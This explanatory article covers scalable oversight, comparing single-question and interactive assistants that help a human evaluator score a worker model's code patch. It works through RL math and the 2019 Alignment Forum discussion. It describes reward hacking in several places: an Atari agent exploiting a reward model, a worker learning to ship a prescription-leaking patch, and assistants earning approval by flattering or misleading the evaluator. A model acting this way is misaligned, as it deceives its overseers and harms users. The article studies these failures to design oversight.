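# Interactive and single-question assistants for evaluating rewards in scalable oversight

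## Why an evaluator needs an assistant, and the two kinds of assistant

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge on their own. Some proposed solutions give the human supervisor a second AI system, usually called an assistant, to help. A single-question assistant receives one question about the work, gives one answer, and earns a score for that answer alone. An interactive assistant exchanges several messages with the supervisor before the supervisor reaches a verdict. The choice between them affects how much the supervisor can find out and how the assistant learns during training.

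### Where a reward comes from

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model produces some behavior and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. In chess or Go, a few lines of code can compute the reward because the rules determine who won. No such code exists for a legal memo or a redesign of a city's bus network, so the reward has to start as a judgment by an evaluator, who is a person working alone or with AI help. The model whose output the evaluator scores is called the worker.

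RL usually needs far more attempts than a person has time to score. The common remedy is a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict the evaluator's verdicts from a sample of them and then scores the worker's other attempts automatically. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the general form of this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The person only has to recognize good work, while the RL algorithm learns how to produce it. The approach depends on their stated assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions. Asking for an explanation as well makes evaluation the easier task again, since checking an explanation usually takes less work than writing one.

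Even if evaluating a result is easier than producing it, evaluation may still be too hard for the evaluator. Leike and colleagues give the examples of x86 machine code, corporate computer networks, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem may take a long time to appear. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call some tasks "beyond human scale" because a single person can neither perform them nor understand enough of the situation to judge an AI's performance. The evaluator could sometimes wait for the results, for instance by watching economic growth for several years after a policy decision, but a model learns very slowly from such feedback.

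Wrong verdicts also do more damage in training than in a one-off inspection. RL reinforces whatever scores well, so the worker can learn to exploit a blind spot in the evaluator. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed.

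The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which treats the difficulty mainly as a shortage of time. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose reward would ideally reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess under a rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes skill instead, because the systems being supervised may outperform people at most of what the task requires.

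The shortage of time is already easy to see in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI tools. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's code changes carried its "created by AI" label. Each reviewer was handling roughly twice as many changes as before, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality held up, although neither count would include flaws that nobody had noticed. The study also covers only one firm, which is unusually AI-friendly.

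Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before experts can no longer understand it. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also know of no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, though labs do not publish everything they do.

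An AI assistant's job is to help the evaluator reach a better verdict. The evaluator still makes the decision, whereas an automated reviewer would replace the human one.

### Two ways to train with assisted verdicts

In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person breaks a question into subquestions. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the replies into an answer to the original question. The person and the copies together should do somewhat better than the model alone. Developers then train the model to reproduce the combined system's answers, a step known as distillation, and repeat the process with the stronger model.

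The 2018 experiments tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-coded program standing in for the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a problem, while direct training took tens of millions of solved problems. So the loop can be stable and fairly efficient. The experiments could not test whether people can break up messy real problems this way, a limit Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. The experiments used supervised learning for distillation, but they suspected that many important applications would instead derive a reward from the combined system and train the model on it with RL.

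Recursive reward modeling builds a chain of agents. The evaluator trains the first agent on a task simple enough to judge unaided. That agent then helps the evaluator score a second agent on a harder task, and the second helps with a third. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the evaluator far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each assistant's task must be narrower than writing the novel, and together the tasks must cover everything that matters, because the novelist agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes early in the chain grow into large ones later. They class the method as a form of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of supervised learning.

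The same paper uses an analogy from logic to show what the assistant adds. When the evaluator works alone, training resembles solving a formula of the form ∃x φ(x), where the worker proposes an output x and the evaluator checks whether it has the desired property φ. With an assistant, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). One natural reading is that x is good if it survives every objection y. The assistant then has to find the objection most likely to show that x is bad, and the evaluator only has to judge that one.

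Somebody also has to judge the assistant. In this family of methods, as Bowman and colleagues describe it, people alternate between supervising a model with the help of a critique assistant and supervising the critique assistant by the same means. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature, at least for agents in production, to rank one such method, recursive reward modeling, against debate (in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge) or against reward models that score each step of a worker's reasoning.

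### One patch, two assistants

Suppose a worker submits a 4,000-line patch that makes an online pharmacy's website faster by caching, which means keeping a copy of a finished page so that the server need not build it again. In one place, the new code saves a customer's order page under the page's address without recording which customer it belongs to, so anyone else who opens that address in the next minute sees the first customer's prescriptions. All the tests pass because each logs in only one customer. The evaluator is an engineer with an hour to review the patch, and her score will be the worker's reward.

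She asks a single-question assistant, "What is the most serious flaw?" and it replies with a paragraph. If it names the caching error and the file, she can open the file, read twenty lines and mark the patch down. If it points to a slow database query instead, she can check the query, but she can't ask what else might be wrong or how sure the assistant is. In either case, the training is simple to describe. Somebody scores how useful the paragraph was, and that score is the assistant's reward.

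An interactive assistant lets the evaluator ask follow-up questions. When it tells her that the caching looks risky, she asks which line decides where a page goes in the cache, then what happens when two customers open the same address, then whether any test logs in two customers at once. She would probably not have thought of the last question without the earlier answers. After six exchanges, she scores the patch. If her score is right, it is no longer clear which of the assistant's messages to credit. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

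The engineer can ask many questions and still use only single-question assistants. For example, the engineer could put ten questions to ten fresh copies of a model, much as the person in iterated amplification does. Each copy would be a single-question assistant as long as its score depended only on its own answer.

### The exchange of February 2019

The distinction comes from a short discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. In February 2019 William Saunders, writing as William_S (2019) in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, tried to work out what iterated amplification looks like when distillation uses RL. He was used to thinking of a version in which the model imitates the combined system. In the RL version the model samples an answer X to a question Y, and the combined system then answers a question of its own: "How good is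 answer X to Y?" That rating is the reward. The training step changes the model's parameters in proportion to

rating × ∇ log p(X),

where p(X) is the probability that the model gives to the answer X, and the gradient ∇ log p(X) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. Highly rated answers therefore gain ground on poorly rated ones. This is an old RL algorithm called REINFORCE.

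Some of the questions William_S had in mind ask for help with an evaluation. One asks for "the most useful information to provide" about the consequences of an action, and the model learns to answer it by maximizing a rating of how useful the information is. If the action is accepting the pharmacy's patch, the model acts as a single-question assistant.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, who wrote the research digest Alignment Newsletter, asked why the scheme uses RL at all. RL normally maximizes a sum of rewards over time, he pointed out, and is difficult because of credit assignment. In this scheme, only the immediate reward for one answer counts.

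Paul Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification, replied that the algorithm still needs REINFORCE and a value function baseline, because the model has to output its answer one word at a time. (A baseline is an estimate of the expected reward, which the algorithm subtracts from the actual reward to make learning steadier.) He thought "RL" was the normal name for such a problem, but said it could also be called "contextual bandits". In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and collects a reward, and the choice has no effect on later situations. He added that one could replace the assistants who answer a single question with an assistant that the evaluator can interact with, "in which case it's generic RL".

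By generic RL he meant the full problem, in which actions change later situations and the reward may come only at the end. He explained later in the thread that he also counts one-shot bandit problems as RL, so he was contrasting a special case of RL with the general one. Shah asked whether the interactive arrangement was the same as recursive reward modeling. Shah listed the post in that month's newsletter but held off on summarizing it because the discussion was still going on.

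Christiano made his remark about interactive assistants in a single sentence and gave no argument for it. He probably had in mind that, as in the pharmacy example, the assistant's first reply shapes the engineer's second question, and she judges the patch only after the last reply. A designer could still score each reply separately, and "generic RL" might not then be the right name for the assistant's training. Christiano also didn't discuss whether the engineer would judge the patch any better after six exchanges than after one good paragraph.

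## The single-question assistant as a one-step learning problem

A contextual bandit has an exact definition, and an assistant that answers isolated questions fits it closely. In each round a question x arrives from some distribution ρ of questions. The assistant picks an answer y with probability π(y | x), where π, the policy, stands for the way the model currently answers. It receives a reward r(x, y). The next round brings a fresh question from ρ, whatever y was. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward,

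J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x from ρ and y from π(· | x).

The name "contextual bandit" comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler choosing among several machines finds out only what the chosen one pays. "Contextual" means that he gets some information before choosing, which here is the question. The engineer reviewing the pharmacy patch rates only the paragraph she received, so the assistant doesn't learn how she would have rated a different one. It therefore has to try a variety of answers during training.

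*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formulates the general problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which adds a transition probability P(x′ | x, y), the chance that situation x′ follows when the learner does y in situation x. In the bandit, this probability is ρ(x′), which does not depend on the answer y. Many methods for training language models on human preferences make the same simplification by treating prompts as independent.

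The set of possible answers can be any size. William_S gives examples ranging from the few moves available in an Atari game to answers of under 100 characters and answers of unlimited length. The definition stays the same as the set grows, but good answers become much harder to find.

### Leaving later questions out

In practice, an answer often affects the next question. If the assistant tells the engineer that the caching looks risky, she will probably ask about caching next, even if she asks a fresh copy of the model. Training can still treat each question as a separate bandit problem if it rewards each answer based only on that answer's rating.

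Christiano made this choice in ALBA, a 2016 proposal that preceded iterated amplification. ALBA treats an agent's decisions as independent of one another, which he considered easier to learn and important for alignment, although the proposal also has an extension to sequences of decisions. In slides from the following January, Christiano (2017) summarized the project as "bootstrapping reward functions for RL" and named producing the reward function as the key challenge. Using a learner that does not look ahead shifts the difficulty to the reward function, because the evaluator's rating has to include her guess about what an answer will lead to.

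A training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", builds on Christiano's earlier work and makes this division of labor explicit. The optimization has no foresight, so any foresight the agent acquires comes from the evaluator's approval. The evaluator must base that approval on how good an action looks for the future, without waiting to see what happens. This condition is stricter than the definition of a bandit, because a bandit's reward could depend on whether the pharmacy's website leaked any prescriptions in the month after the review.

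Short-sighted training is useful because it doesn't reward the assistant for prompting needless follow-up questions. If the assistant's reward for its first answer also included its ratings on the engineer's next five questions, a vague first answer that led her to ask five easy follow-ups might earn more than a paragraph that settled the matter at once. Under one-step scoring, the vague answer earns only its own poor rating.

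The one-step framing describes what training rewards. Such training may produce a model that ignores the future when it reasons, but does not guarantee it. An episode is the stretch of behavior over which a learner's rewards are added up, so in the one-step problem, or bandit, it is one question and one answer. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the distinction with a toy example in which an agent can press a button for a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Training on the current episode alone favors pressing the button. But a model that presses it could be ignoring the future or following a longer plan, and its behavior in training would look the same.

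### One update, worked through

Suppose the engineer asks for the patch's most serious flaw, and the assistant has three possible answers. It gives each answer with some probability, and she would rate her approval of each from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Probability | Approval | Approval minus mean | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caching error | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.49 | +0.098 |
| A slow database query | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
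| Confusing variable names | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.31 | −0.093 |

The mean approval J is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.41. To produce the probabilities, the model computes a raw score z for each answer, known as a logit, and converts the logits with the softmax formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating the mean approval with respect to one logit gives

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J),

which yields the last column of the table. The logit of the caching answer goes up even though the model rarely gives that answer. The database answer earns almost exactly the average, so its logit barely moves. If training adds these gradients to the logits once, the three probabilities become about 0.22, 0.50 and 0.28, and the mean approval rises to 0.43.

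This calculation uses the approval of all three answers, but the engineer reads only one. REINFORCE, the algorithm in William_S's post, gets the same gradient on average from single samples. The update is proportional to

(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x),

where b is the baseline. For the logits, ∇ log π equals 1 − p for the answer the model gave and −p for each of the others.

Suppose the model complains about variable names. Without a baseline, the update raises this bad answer's logit by 0.07 and lowers the caching answer's by 0.02, because the approval of 0.1 is positive. Such mistakes cancel out over many samples, because good answers are reinforced more strongly than bad ones, but they make learning noisy. With a baseline of 0.41, the same sample lowers the bad answer's logit by 0.217 and raises the caching answer's by 0.062. Subtracting a constant does not change the average update, but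 in this example it cuts the variance of the caching answer's update from about 0.097 to 0.022.

In real training nobody knows the mean approval in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses two estimates that are easy to compute. One is the running average of all rewards so far. The other, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the average of the rest. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the baseline for the first is 0.3, so that answer gets a push proportional to 0.6. With four samples, the model has to answer every question four times, and something, usually a reward model, has to score all four answers. A third option is the value function that Christiano mentioned, a trained network that predicts the reward.

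### Why a one-step problem still calls for RL

Shah had asked why anyone would need RL when there is only one reward and no credit assignment. Part of the answer is that the engineer evaluates the assistant's paragraph by giving it a number, such as 0.4. If she wrote out the ideal paragraph instead, supervised learning could calculate how to change each parameter to make that paragraph more likely. But no formula connects the assistant's words to her number, so training cannot calculate which small change in wording would have raised it. A reward model is a formula, but the assistant must still choose one word or another, and there is no gradual path from "database" to "cache". REINFORCE needs only the number and the probability that the assistant assigned to its own answer. In the comments under William_S's post, Shah described REINFORCE as the standard method for rewards that one cannot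 differentiate through. Christiano distinguishes RL from supervised learning by this inability to differentiate through the reward.

The rest of the answer is that a language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

An 80-token answer therefore consists of 80 choices. Shah worked out a sequential problem that he thought Christiano might have in mind. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action appends a word. Only the action that ends the answer earns a reward, which is the evaluator's rating of the whole answer. Shah suggested that this might explain the value function baseline, which had puzzled him.

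It does explain what such a baseline could do. Suppose all three answers about the patch begin with "The most serious flaw is in the", and the expected approval after those words is 0.41. If the next word is "cache", the expected approval rises to 0.9. A value function that tracked this could credit "cache" with the rise of 0.49 and give the opening words no credit, so there is some credit assignment within a single answer.

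Writing an answer word by word is still a much easier problem than holding a conversation, because nobody replies between the words. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that once the model has chosen a word, the next state is, with probability 1, the old text with that word added. In a conversation, the next state also contains what the other party wrote, which the model can influence but not determine. For example, the engineer might ask about something the assistant could not have expected from the earlier messages.

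Because nothing from outside enters the sequence, the complete answer can be treated as a single action chosen from a very large set. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls this the completion-level view, which gives a contextual bandit. It calls the alternative, in which each next token is an action, the token-level view, which gives an MDP. The same policies are optimal under both views if there is a single final reward and later steps are not discounted.

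*SeeUPO* (2026) extends the answer-level view to conversations. If each complete answer counts as one step, a single-turn task is a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task is a standard MDP. This is essentially Christiano's 2019 distinction, which depends on counting answers as steps, because even the single-question assistant faces a sequence of decisions if each word is a step.

### Treating the whole answer as one action

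In 2024 the standard RL algorithm for language models was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which treats each token as an action and trains a separate network to estimate the value of partial answers. Ahmadian and colleagues doubted that this added complexity was justified, since the reward arrives only after the last token. They fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, to write summaries and to respond helpfully and harmlessly in dialogue. GPT-4, in place of human judges, compared their outputs with reference texts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

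| Method | What counts as an action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Whole answer | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with running average | Whole answer | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Basic policy gradient | Each token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Each token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because the two methods differ mainly in what they treat as an action. Treating the whole answer as one action scored slightly higher, so modeling partial answers gained nothing. PPO's much lower scores are weaker evidence because it differs in several other ways. Its dialogue answers with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, so that training run may have gone wrong for unrelated reasons.

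Earlier research had found REINFORCE too noisy for choosing among so many possible texts. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this finding to weak starting points. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which leaves far less to explore. Their observations of PPO fit this explanation. PPO earned higher rewards the less it relied on its value estimates to reduce noise, and clipping, its safeguard against overly large updates, took effect less than 5% of the time.

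The experiment used short texts and no human judges. A 60-token answer contains few decisions to divide credit among, so word-level credit might help more with an assistant that wrote a ten-page analysis of the pharmacy patch.

Developers have since used both views, sometimes in one algorithm. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) explains that PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, meaning how much better that token was than expected. GRPO, a popular alternative, drops the value network and gives every token in a response the same advantage. It therefore updates the tokens individually but assigns credit as a bandit algorithm would. The paper objects to this uniform credit for agents that reason and act over several turns, whose tokens include both private reasoning and the actions themselves.

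*SPPO* (2026) instead treats an entire chain of reasoning as one indivisible action in a contextual bandit, even for problems that need long solutions. Its value function only estimates how solvable the question is for the model, not how good half-finished reasoning is. *RAPID* (2025) also uses a one-step formulation, for mathematics and coding. It mentions earlier findings that rewards for intermediate steps may not help there, because it is hard to predict whether a partial answer is on the right track. The engineer would have the same trouble rating the first half of a sentence about caching.

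This simplicity means the assistant requires more training data. If its paragraph names the right file but gives the wrong cause, and the engineer rates it 0.6, the update makes both the good and bad parts more likely or both less likely. The model can learn to tell them apart only from other samples in which they occur separately.

### Imitating the evaluator's answers or learning from her ratings

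Iterated amplification offers another way to train the same assistant. The combined system, made up of a person and copies of the model, can rate the assistant's answers or write answers for the assistant to imitate. William_S argued that the two methods do nearly the same thing.

His imitation update starts with the model's current answer and samples other possible answers. The combined system rates each one, and training raises the probability of the highest-rated answer. His RL update is REINFORCE with the combined system's rating as the reward. Given unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both reach the answer the combined system rates highest. In practice, he expected imitation to produce fewer surprises and to learn faster when human data gives the model a good start, because it needs less exploration. REINFORCE could be faster when that start is poor or when the model cannot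 reproduce the human demonstrations exactly.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why an imitator would look for the top-rated answer. If the combined system searches only a little, perhaps for safety, a faithful imitator should do the same. Shah agreed and classed both of William_S's updates as RL. He wrote that the supposed imitation update combines random search with gradient steps, and that replacing the combined system's rating with any other reward function turns it into an ordinary RL algorithm. To imitate the combined system properly, one would have it answer many questions itself and train the model on the resulting question-answer pairs.

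In the pharmacy example, suppose the engineer and her helpers, when they answer the question themselves, name the caching error 60% of the time and the slow query 40% of the time. A perfect imitator gives the same mixture, with an average approval of 0.70. A perfect RL learner always names the caching error and earns 0.90. It does better than the people who rate it, but maximizing approval would also lead it to any answer they overrate.

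William_S replied that he had in mind a person who may do anything while demonstrating, including searching through all possible answers. He added that people could be instructed to search less, but that this might be hard to do without weakening the system. His reply supports the claim that imitation can reach the same answers, but it does not make his update a form of imitation. Shah's classification seems right, since the ratings determine what the model learns. The distinction matters in practice because part of imitation's appeal is that the model stays close to what people have shown it. William_S himself worried that a long series of RL updates could take the model far from its human demonstrators, and he was most optimistic about combining the two methods.

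Mathematically there is a continuum between them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) considers what happens when training keeps only the samples with positive reward. The objective becomes

Σ μ(τ) R(τ) log π(τ),

where the sum runs over the samples τ that training keeps, μ(τ) is the probability that the source of the samples produces τ, and R(τ) is its reward. If every kept sample has a reward of 1 and the source is a fixed set of human texts, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If the model produces the samples itself, it is a form of RL without negative examples. Leaving out the bad samples prevents them from destabilizing the training. It also keeps the model close to the source, which limits how far it can improve before someone has to draw new samples.

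Ahmadian and colleagues compared RAFT, a method much like William_S's imitation update, with RLOO. RAFT samples several answers and trains the model to reproduce the one the reward model ranks highest. RLOO uses all the samples, including the bad ones. With four samples per question, RLOO won 61.9% of comparisons on average and RAFT 59.5%. With two, the figures were 61.3% and 56.1%. Adding large amounts of random noise to the rewards also hurt RAFT more, because it trains on the wrong answer whenever the top ranking is wrong. A hurried engineer's ratings would be noisy too, which favors RLOO, but her errors would probably not be random. If she consistently overrates confident paragraphs, both methods will train the model to write them.

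## The interactive assistant as a reinforcement learner

The single-question assistant's learning problem is simple because its answer doesn't affect the next question. But when an engineer asks follow-up questions about the pharmacy patch, each one depends on the answer she has just read. RL researchers call the interactive assistant's problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the learner sees only part of the situation.

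### A conversation as a decision process

A conversation about the patch fits the definition as follows.

| Part of the POMDP | In the patch review |
|---|---|
| State | The patch, the transcript so far and the engineer's beliefs about the patch |
| Observation | The patch and the transcript |
| Action | The assistant's next message |
| Transition | The engineer reads the message, revises her beliefs and replies or gives her verdict |
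| Reward | Nothing until the verdict, then one number |

The assistant cannot see the engineer's beliefs, so it has to infer them from what she types. She may already suspect the caching, or she may wrongly assume that a login check protects every stored page. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that she is an expert on caching. She then asks what a cache key is (the label under which the code stores a page), a question that 5% of experts and 40% of other engineers would ask at this point. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is an expert falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%, so the assistant should probably explain things more plainly in its next message. A language model does not need to do this calculation explicitly, because the transcript it reads contains the same evidence.

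Recent research on chatbots uses the same framework with different hidden information. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), the state combines the conversation so far with a goal that only the user knows, and another language model plays the user. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) hides the user's type, which is fixed during the conversation, and gives the model a running estimate of how likely each type is. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) tracks a user state that changes during the conversation, partly in response to the model's actions. A model of an evaluator also needs a changing state, since the assistant's help is supposed to change her beliefs.

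The bandit assumption that fails is the independence of the next situation from the answer,

P(x′ | x, y) = ρ(x′),

and it fails only within a conversation. Once the engineer has scored this patch, the next one arrives regardless of what the assistant told her.

The assumption would still fail if she asked the same six questions every time. The replies could no longer change how she words her questions, but they would still change her beliefs. For example, an explanation of who can open a cached page is more useful to her if an earlier reply has told her that the patch caches order pages.

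### The gradient over several messages

REINFORCE still works, with one change. Let hₜ be everything the assistant has seen when it writes message t, yₜ the message itself, and eₜ the engineer's beliefs. The probability of a whole conversation τ is

p(τ) = P(h₁, e₁) Πₜ π(yₜ | hₜ) P(hₜ₊₁, eₜ₊₁ | hₜ, eₜ, yₜ),

where the last transition includes her verdict. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the π terms depend on the model's parameters. The terms for the engineer drop out of the derivative, which leaves

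∇J = E[(R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)].

R is the reward for the conversation, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over the assistant's messages. With only one message, this is the bandit update. In a six-message conversation, the same R − b multiplies all six terms, even if the second message settled the matter and the fifth confused the engineer. Training needs replies from her, or from a simulated engineer, to whatever new messages the assistant tries, but it doesn't need a formula for how she thinks.

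In a bandit, each answer to a question has a fixed expected reward r(x, y). A message in a conversation has no such fixed value, because its value depends on how well the assistant handles what comes next. Suppose the assistant can open with "the caching looks risky" or with "one database query is slow". After the database message, the engineer reaches the right verdict half the time. After the caching message, she asks what happens when two customers open the same address. If the assistant answers that well, she is right 90% of the time, and otherwise 30%. With a probability q of answering well, the caching message is worth

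0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q.

An untrained assistant with q = 0.2 gets 0.42 from the caching message, so training makes that message less likely even though it is the better opening. With q = 0.8 the assistant gets 0.78, and training makes the message more likely. The change happens at q = 1/3. An assistant could therefore stop mentioning caching before it has learned to explain it.

Christiano's phrase "generic RL" covers problems like this one, but also far harder ones. The blog post *Specializations of the Master Problem* describes a very general kind of RL in which the agent receives an observation, makes a choice, and receives a reward, with no assumed connection among the three. No effective general algorithm for it is known, and a learner cannot succeed if its choices don't affect its rewards. A patch review is much more manageable because it is short, leaves a readable transcript,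 and starts afresh with every patch.

### One clarifying question

In *Assistance with large language models*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) built nearly the simplest possible interactive assistant. A user asks a factual question. The model, a fine-tuned GPT-3, either answers immediately or asks one clarifying question, reads the reply and then answers. There is no worker's output to score, but the problem has the same structure as the patch review. The model has no direct access to what the user meant, and a clarifying question is useful only if it leads to a better answer.

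The design comes from the assistance framework, which treats a person's preferences as part of the hidden state and asking about them as one of the assistant's actions. Earlier assistance agents used RL or exact POMDP solvers and had worked only in toy grid worlds. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead trained GPT-3 to imitate dialogues in which human labelers had written clarifying questions for 611 vague questions and replies for 1,771 possible meanings. The training data also included 12,311 direct answers to clear questions. The table gives the percentage of final answers that exactly matched a correct one.

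| Model | Vague questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that never asks | 14.0 | 24.4 |
| Assistant, free to choose | 16.1 | 24.2 |
| Assistant, forced to answer directly | 13.4 | 24.4 |
| Assistant, forced to ask first | 16.6 | 20.5 |

Compared with the version forced to answer directly, the version forced to ask had final-answer accuracy 3.2 percentage points higher on vague questions and 3.9 points lower on clear ones. In principle, RL could learn when to ask from the correctness of final answers alone. The imitator had to learn this from its mixture of examples, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that it failed to ask on 44.6% of vague questions. With equal numbers of direct answers and clarifying questions in the training data, that figure fell to 7.1%. But accuracy on vague questions also fell, to 13.1%, probably because the model had seen only 611 direct answers.

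The size of these effects is uncertain because another copy of GPT-3 played the user during the tests. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that the simulated user's clarifications were poor, which would explain some of the loss on clear questions. They expected that extending the method to several rounds would mainly require suitable dialogues. *IntentRL* (2026) uses RL to train an agent that asks clarifying questions over several rounds. A summary of the answers becomes the task description for a separate research agent. The user's intent stays fixed, so the agent only has to discover it, whereas the pharmacy engineer's assistant also has to change the engineer's mind when she is wrong.

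### What to reward the assistant for

The gradient formula works for any R, so someone has to decide what R measures. According to *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, almost the only assumption of RL is that the algorithm actually receives numerical rewards. How much the assistant helps the engineer must therefore be expressed as a number.

Let v be her score for the patch after the conversation and v₀ the score she would have given before it. Let v* be a trusted score from an inspection that is too slow for everyday use, such as a week of testing by specialists. All three run from 0 to 1. The assistant's reward could then be

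- approval, her own rating of how helpful the conversation was;
- agreement, 1 − |v − v*|, which is high when her final score is close to the trusted one;
- improvement, |v₀ − v*| − |v − v*|, which is the amount by which the conversation reduced her error.

Suppose she would have given the pharmacy patch 0.8, because it is fast and passes its tests, while the specialists give it 0.2. One assistant makes her set up two test accounts and watch one customer's prescriptions appear in the other's browser. This takes most of her hour and annoys her. Another gives her a pleasant tour of the new code and never mentions the flaw. On another day, an assistant confirms that a small change to a button works, as she already believed.

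| Conversation | v₀ | v | v* | Approval | Agreement | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tedious cache test | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pleasant tour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Button confirmed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The pleasant tour scores highest on approval, although it left her as wrong as before. The button scores highest on agreement, although she needed no help with it. The cache test scores highest only on improvement.

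The difference between agreement and improvement matters less in training than it appears to from the table. For any one patch, improvement equals agreement minus (1 − |v₀ − v*|). If the engineer records v₀ before the conversation starts, the assistant cannot influence the subtracted term. The term is then just a baseline, so both rewards produce the same gradient on average and rank any two conversations about the same patch alike. Improvement usually makes learning less noisy, because the assistant earns no credit for easy patches. It also helps developers judge whether the assistant is worth having. But if the engineer records her "unaided" score after the first message, the two rewards are no longer equivalent, because an assistant could raise its improvement reward by misleading her at first and correcting her later.

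Such corrections don't make the engineer's approval a measure of accuracy, because she can rate only what she noticed, and she noticed nothing wrong on the pleasant tour. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied human judges working with an AI system that was usually but not always correct, and found that giving them meaningful help is not easy.

Even so, proposals for scalable oversight usually use an approval reward. In William_S's post, this reward is a rating of how useful a piece of information is. In recursive reward modeling, Leike and colleagues also have the user evaluate the assistance itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes an alternative that treats the model's answers as actions and rewards the model according to how well a person performs with access to them. If the person's task is to score patches correctly, this becomes the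 agreement reward. Hubinger suggests that a model trained this way might be more transparent, because it has to learn how to present information to a person.

Approval is popular because it requires only the evaluator, whereas agreement and improvement require a trusted score, which is hardest to get for the tasks where she most needs help. A developer could obtain trusted scores for a sample of tasks, for example by planting known flaws in good patches, and use them to check whether the assistants the evaluator likes also make her more accurate.

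### The assistant's training inside the worker's

After the conversation, the engineer's score v becomes the worker's reward. The assistant thus learns from one number and helps to produce another. If φ stands for the assistant's parameters and θ for the worker's, the two training problems are

assistant: maximize E[R(τ)] over φ, in conversations about patches from worker θ;

worker: maximize E[v(w)] over θ, where the engineer scores patch w with the help of assistant φ.

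Suppose the worker could also write a safe version of the patch, which caches less and runs more slowly, and the engineer would give it a reward of 0.7 with either assistant. The leaking version earns 0.8 with the assistant that gives pleasant tours, so training teaches the worker to leak prescriptions. It earns only 0.3 with the assistant that insists on the cache test, and the worker learns to avoid the leak. A flaw in the assistant's reward can therefore become a flaw in the worker, even if the worker's training works perfectly.

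The worker also changes the flaws the assistant has to deal with. Once patches with leaking caches score badly, the worker may produce patches with a different flaw that the assistant has never seen, such as copying prescriptions into a shared log file. Leike and colleagues say that training the agents one after another is conceptually clearer, but that joint training may make more sense in practice because each agent then learns from the right distribution of cases. To keep small errors from growing along the chain, they suggest using groups of agents or training agents to look for mistakes.

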